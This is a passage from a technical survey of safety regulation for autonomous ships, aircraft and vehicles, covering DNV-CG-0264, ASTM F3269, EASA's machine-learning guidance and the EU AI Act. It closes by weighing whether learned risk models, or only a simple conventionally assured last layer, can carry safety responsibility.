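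DNV, a company that inspects and classifies ships, recommends a process for approving new autonomous or remotely controlled functions in its guideline DNV-CG-0264. The process aims for safety at least equal to that of a conventional vessel. Designers describe the planned operation, analyse its risks and define minimum risk conditions for situations that the ship cannot handle normally. The guideline is advisory, but an owner who wants one of DNV's four notations for autonomous ships, which cover navigation, engineering, operations and safety, must follow DNV's classification rules.

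For the risk assessment, designers can use a tool that the European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned. Neurohr and colleagues explain that the tool rates each scenario by its worst outcome, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the ship's exposure to the conditions that make the scenario possible. It puts less weight on the probability of systematic failures, such as design errors in software. This avoids unsupported estimates, but the approved assessment may then contain no probabilities to use in an onboard Bayesian network.

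*Risk-Informed Path Planning* reports that the IMO code and DNV's guidance both require verification that an operation is sufficiently safe. The paper also argues that autonomy requires risk analysis while the ship is under way, but this is a research argument rather than a requirement of either document. A ship could comply with both through a risk assessment done on shore, an operating envelope and a fallback.

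### Aircraft

ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard last revised in 2021, applies the idea behind the Simplex architecture to aircraft. A monitor switches to a recovery function before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. An aviation authority can accept the standard as a way of meeting its binding requirements. The standard requires the monitor to enforce limits, but not to estimate the probability of an accident.

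The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, but not more autonomous ones. Under the guidance, applicants should design the system to check whether its inputs stay within both the range and the distribution of its operating conditions. The distribution check amounts to out-of-distribution detection, and the guidance contains one of the most explicit calls for it in any official document. The guidance is not binding, but EASA began consulting on more formal specifications in November 2025.

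### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence across sectors, and its duties for high-risk systems include risk management and human oversight. Most of those duties do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, civil aircraft and marine equipment, but the Act requires the EU to take them into account when it writes new rules under each sector's own law. A robotaxi manufacturer's duties therefore come mainly from the type-approval regulation.

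The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in road traffic management, and the later one applies to AI in regulated products. The postponement does not delay the driving rules described above. Many mobile robots come under machinery law, and Schneider and colleagues note that its new version addresses autonomous mobile machines.

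### Can a learned risk model carry safety responsibility?

The rules above do not settle whether a safety case may depend on a risk model with learned parts. The EU regulation lists redundancy, diverse systems and partial operation as examples of protective designs, but does not require any part to be free of machine learning.

Schneider and colleagues at Fraunhofer prefer to give the responsibility to the simple, conventionally assured last layer described earlier, and to use learned risk models only in the outer layers in front of it. Their reason is that researchers lack strong evidence that a learned component will always work as intended.

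The arrangement also makes the evidence easier to collect. Suppose the target is one serious crash in 10 million hours, and the last layer fails once in 1,000 uses. The system then meets the target if it uses the last layer no more than once in 10,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours of driving without using the last layer, or 300 hours for each of 100 test cars. Showing the target directly would take about 30 million hours without a serious crash.

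But by the same calculation, if the outer layers needed help once in 100 hours, there would be a serious crash every 100,000 hours, a hundred times the target rate. Safety therefore depends partly on the learned layers, whatever the safety case calls them. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, but slush that covers every sensor would make them fail together.

Another objection is that a safety margin can't be both independent of the risk model and adjusted by it. In the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car needed a gap of 11 metres on a dry road and 23 on a wet one. If the last layer always enforces 23 metres, it is independent of the model, but the car keeps a longer gap than it needs on dry roads. If a learned model may shorten the gap to 11 metres, mistaking a wet road for a dry one cuts the gap by more than half. Engineers could let the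 model only lengthen the gap, which is safer but gives up much of the performance that dynamic risk management is meant to recover.

A simple layer also protects only against dangers that simple sensors can detect. Radar braking can stop a car before it hits a wall, but it cannot interpret a police officer's signal or recognise that a row of cones closes a lane. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a situation often requires learned perception. For such hazards, a manufacturer has to rely on the learned part or keep the car away from places where they occur.

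The opposing view is that engineers should assure the learned component itself. ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's guidance provide for safety requirements on learned components, backed by evidence from data, tests and monitoring. Supporters of this view can fairly reply that no component always works and an acceptable failure rate is enough. But that rate is hard to demonstrate for the conditions on the road, since a detector that performs well in daylight may miss most people in fog.

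Avoiding machine learning does not make a risk model trustworthy either. Gezer and colleagues built their ship's network by hand and chose its weights themselves. Its probabilities could be wrong even if a programmer implemented it flawlessly, to the strictest software standard. Conventional assurance is most convincing for a layer that makes a few physical checks, such as whether a car can stop within the measured distance. It seems best to let that layer override the rest of the system where it can detect the danger. For other dangers, the operating limits should depend on how much evidence supports the learned part.
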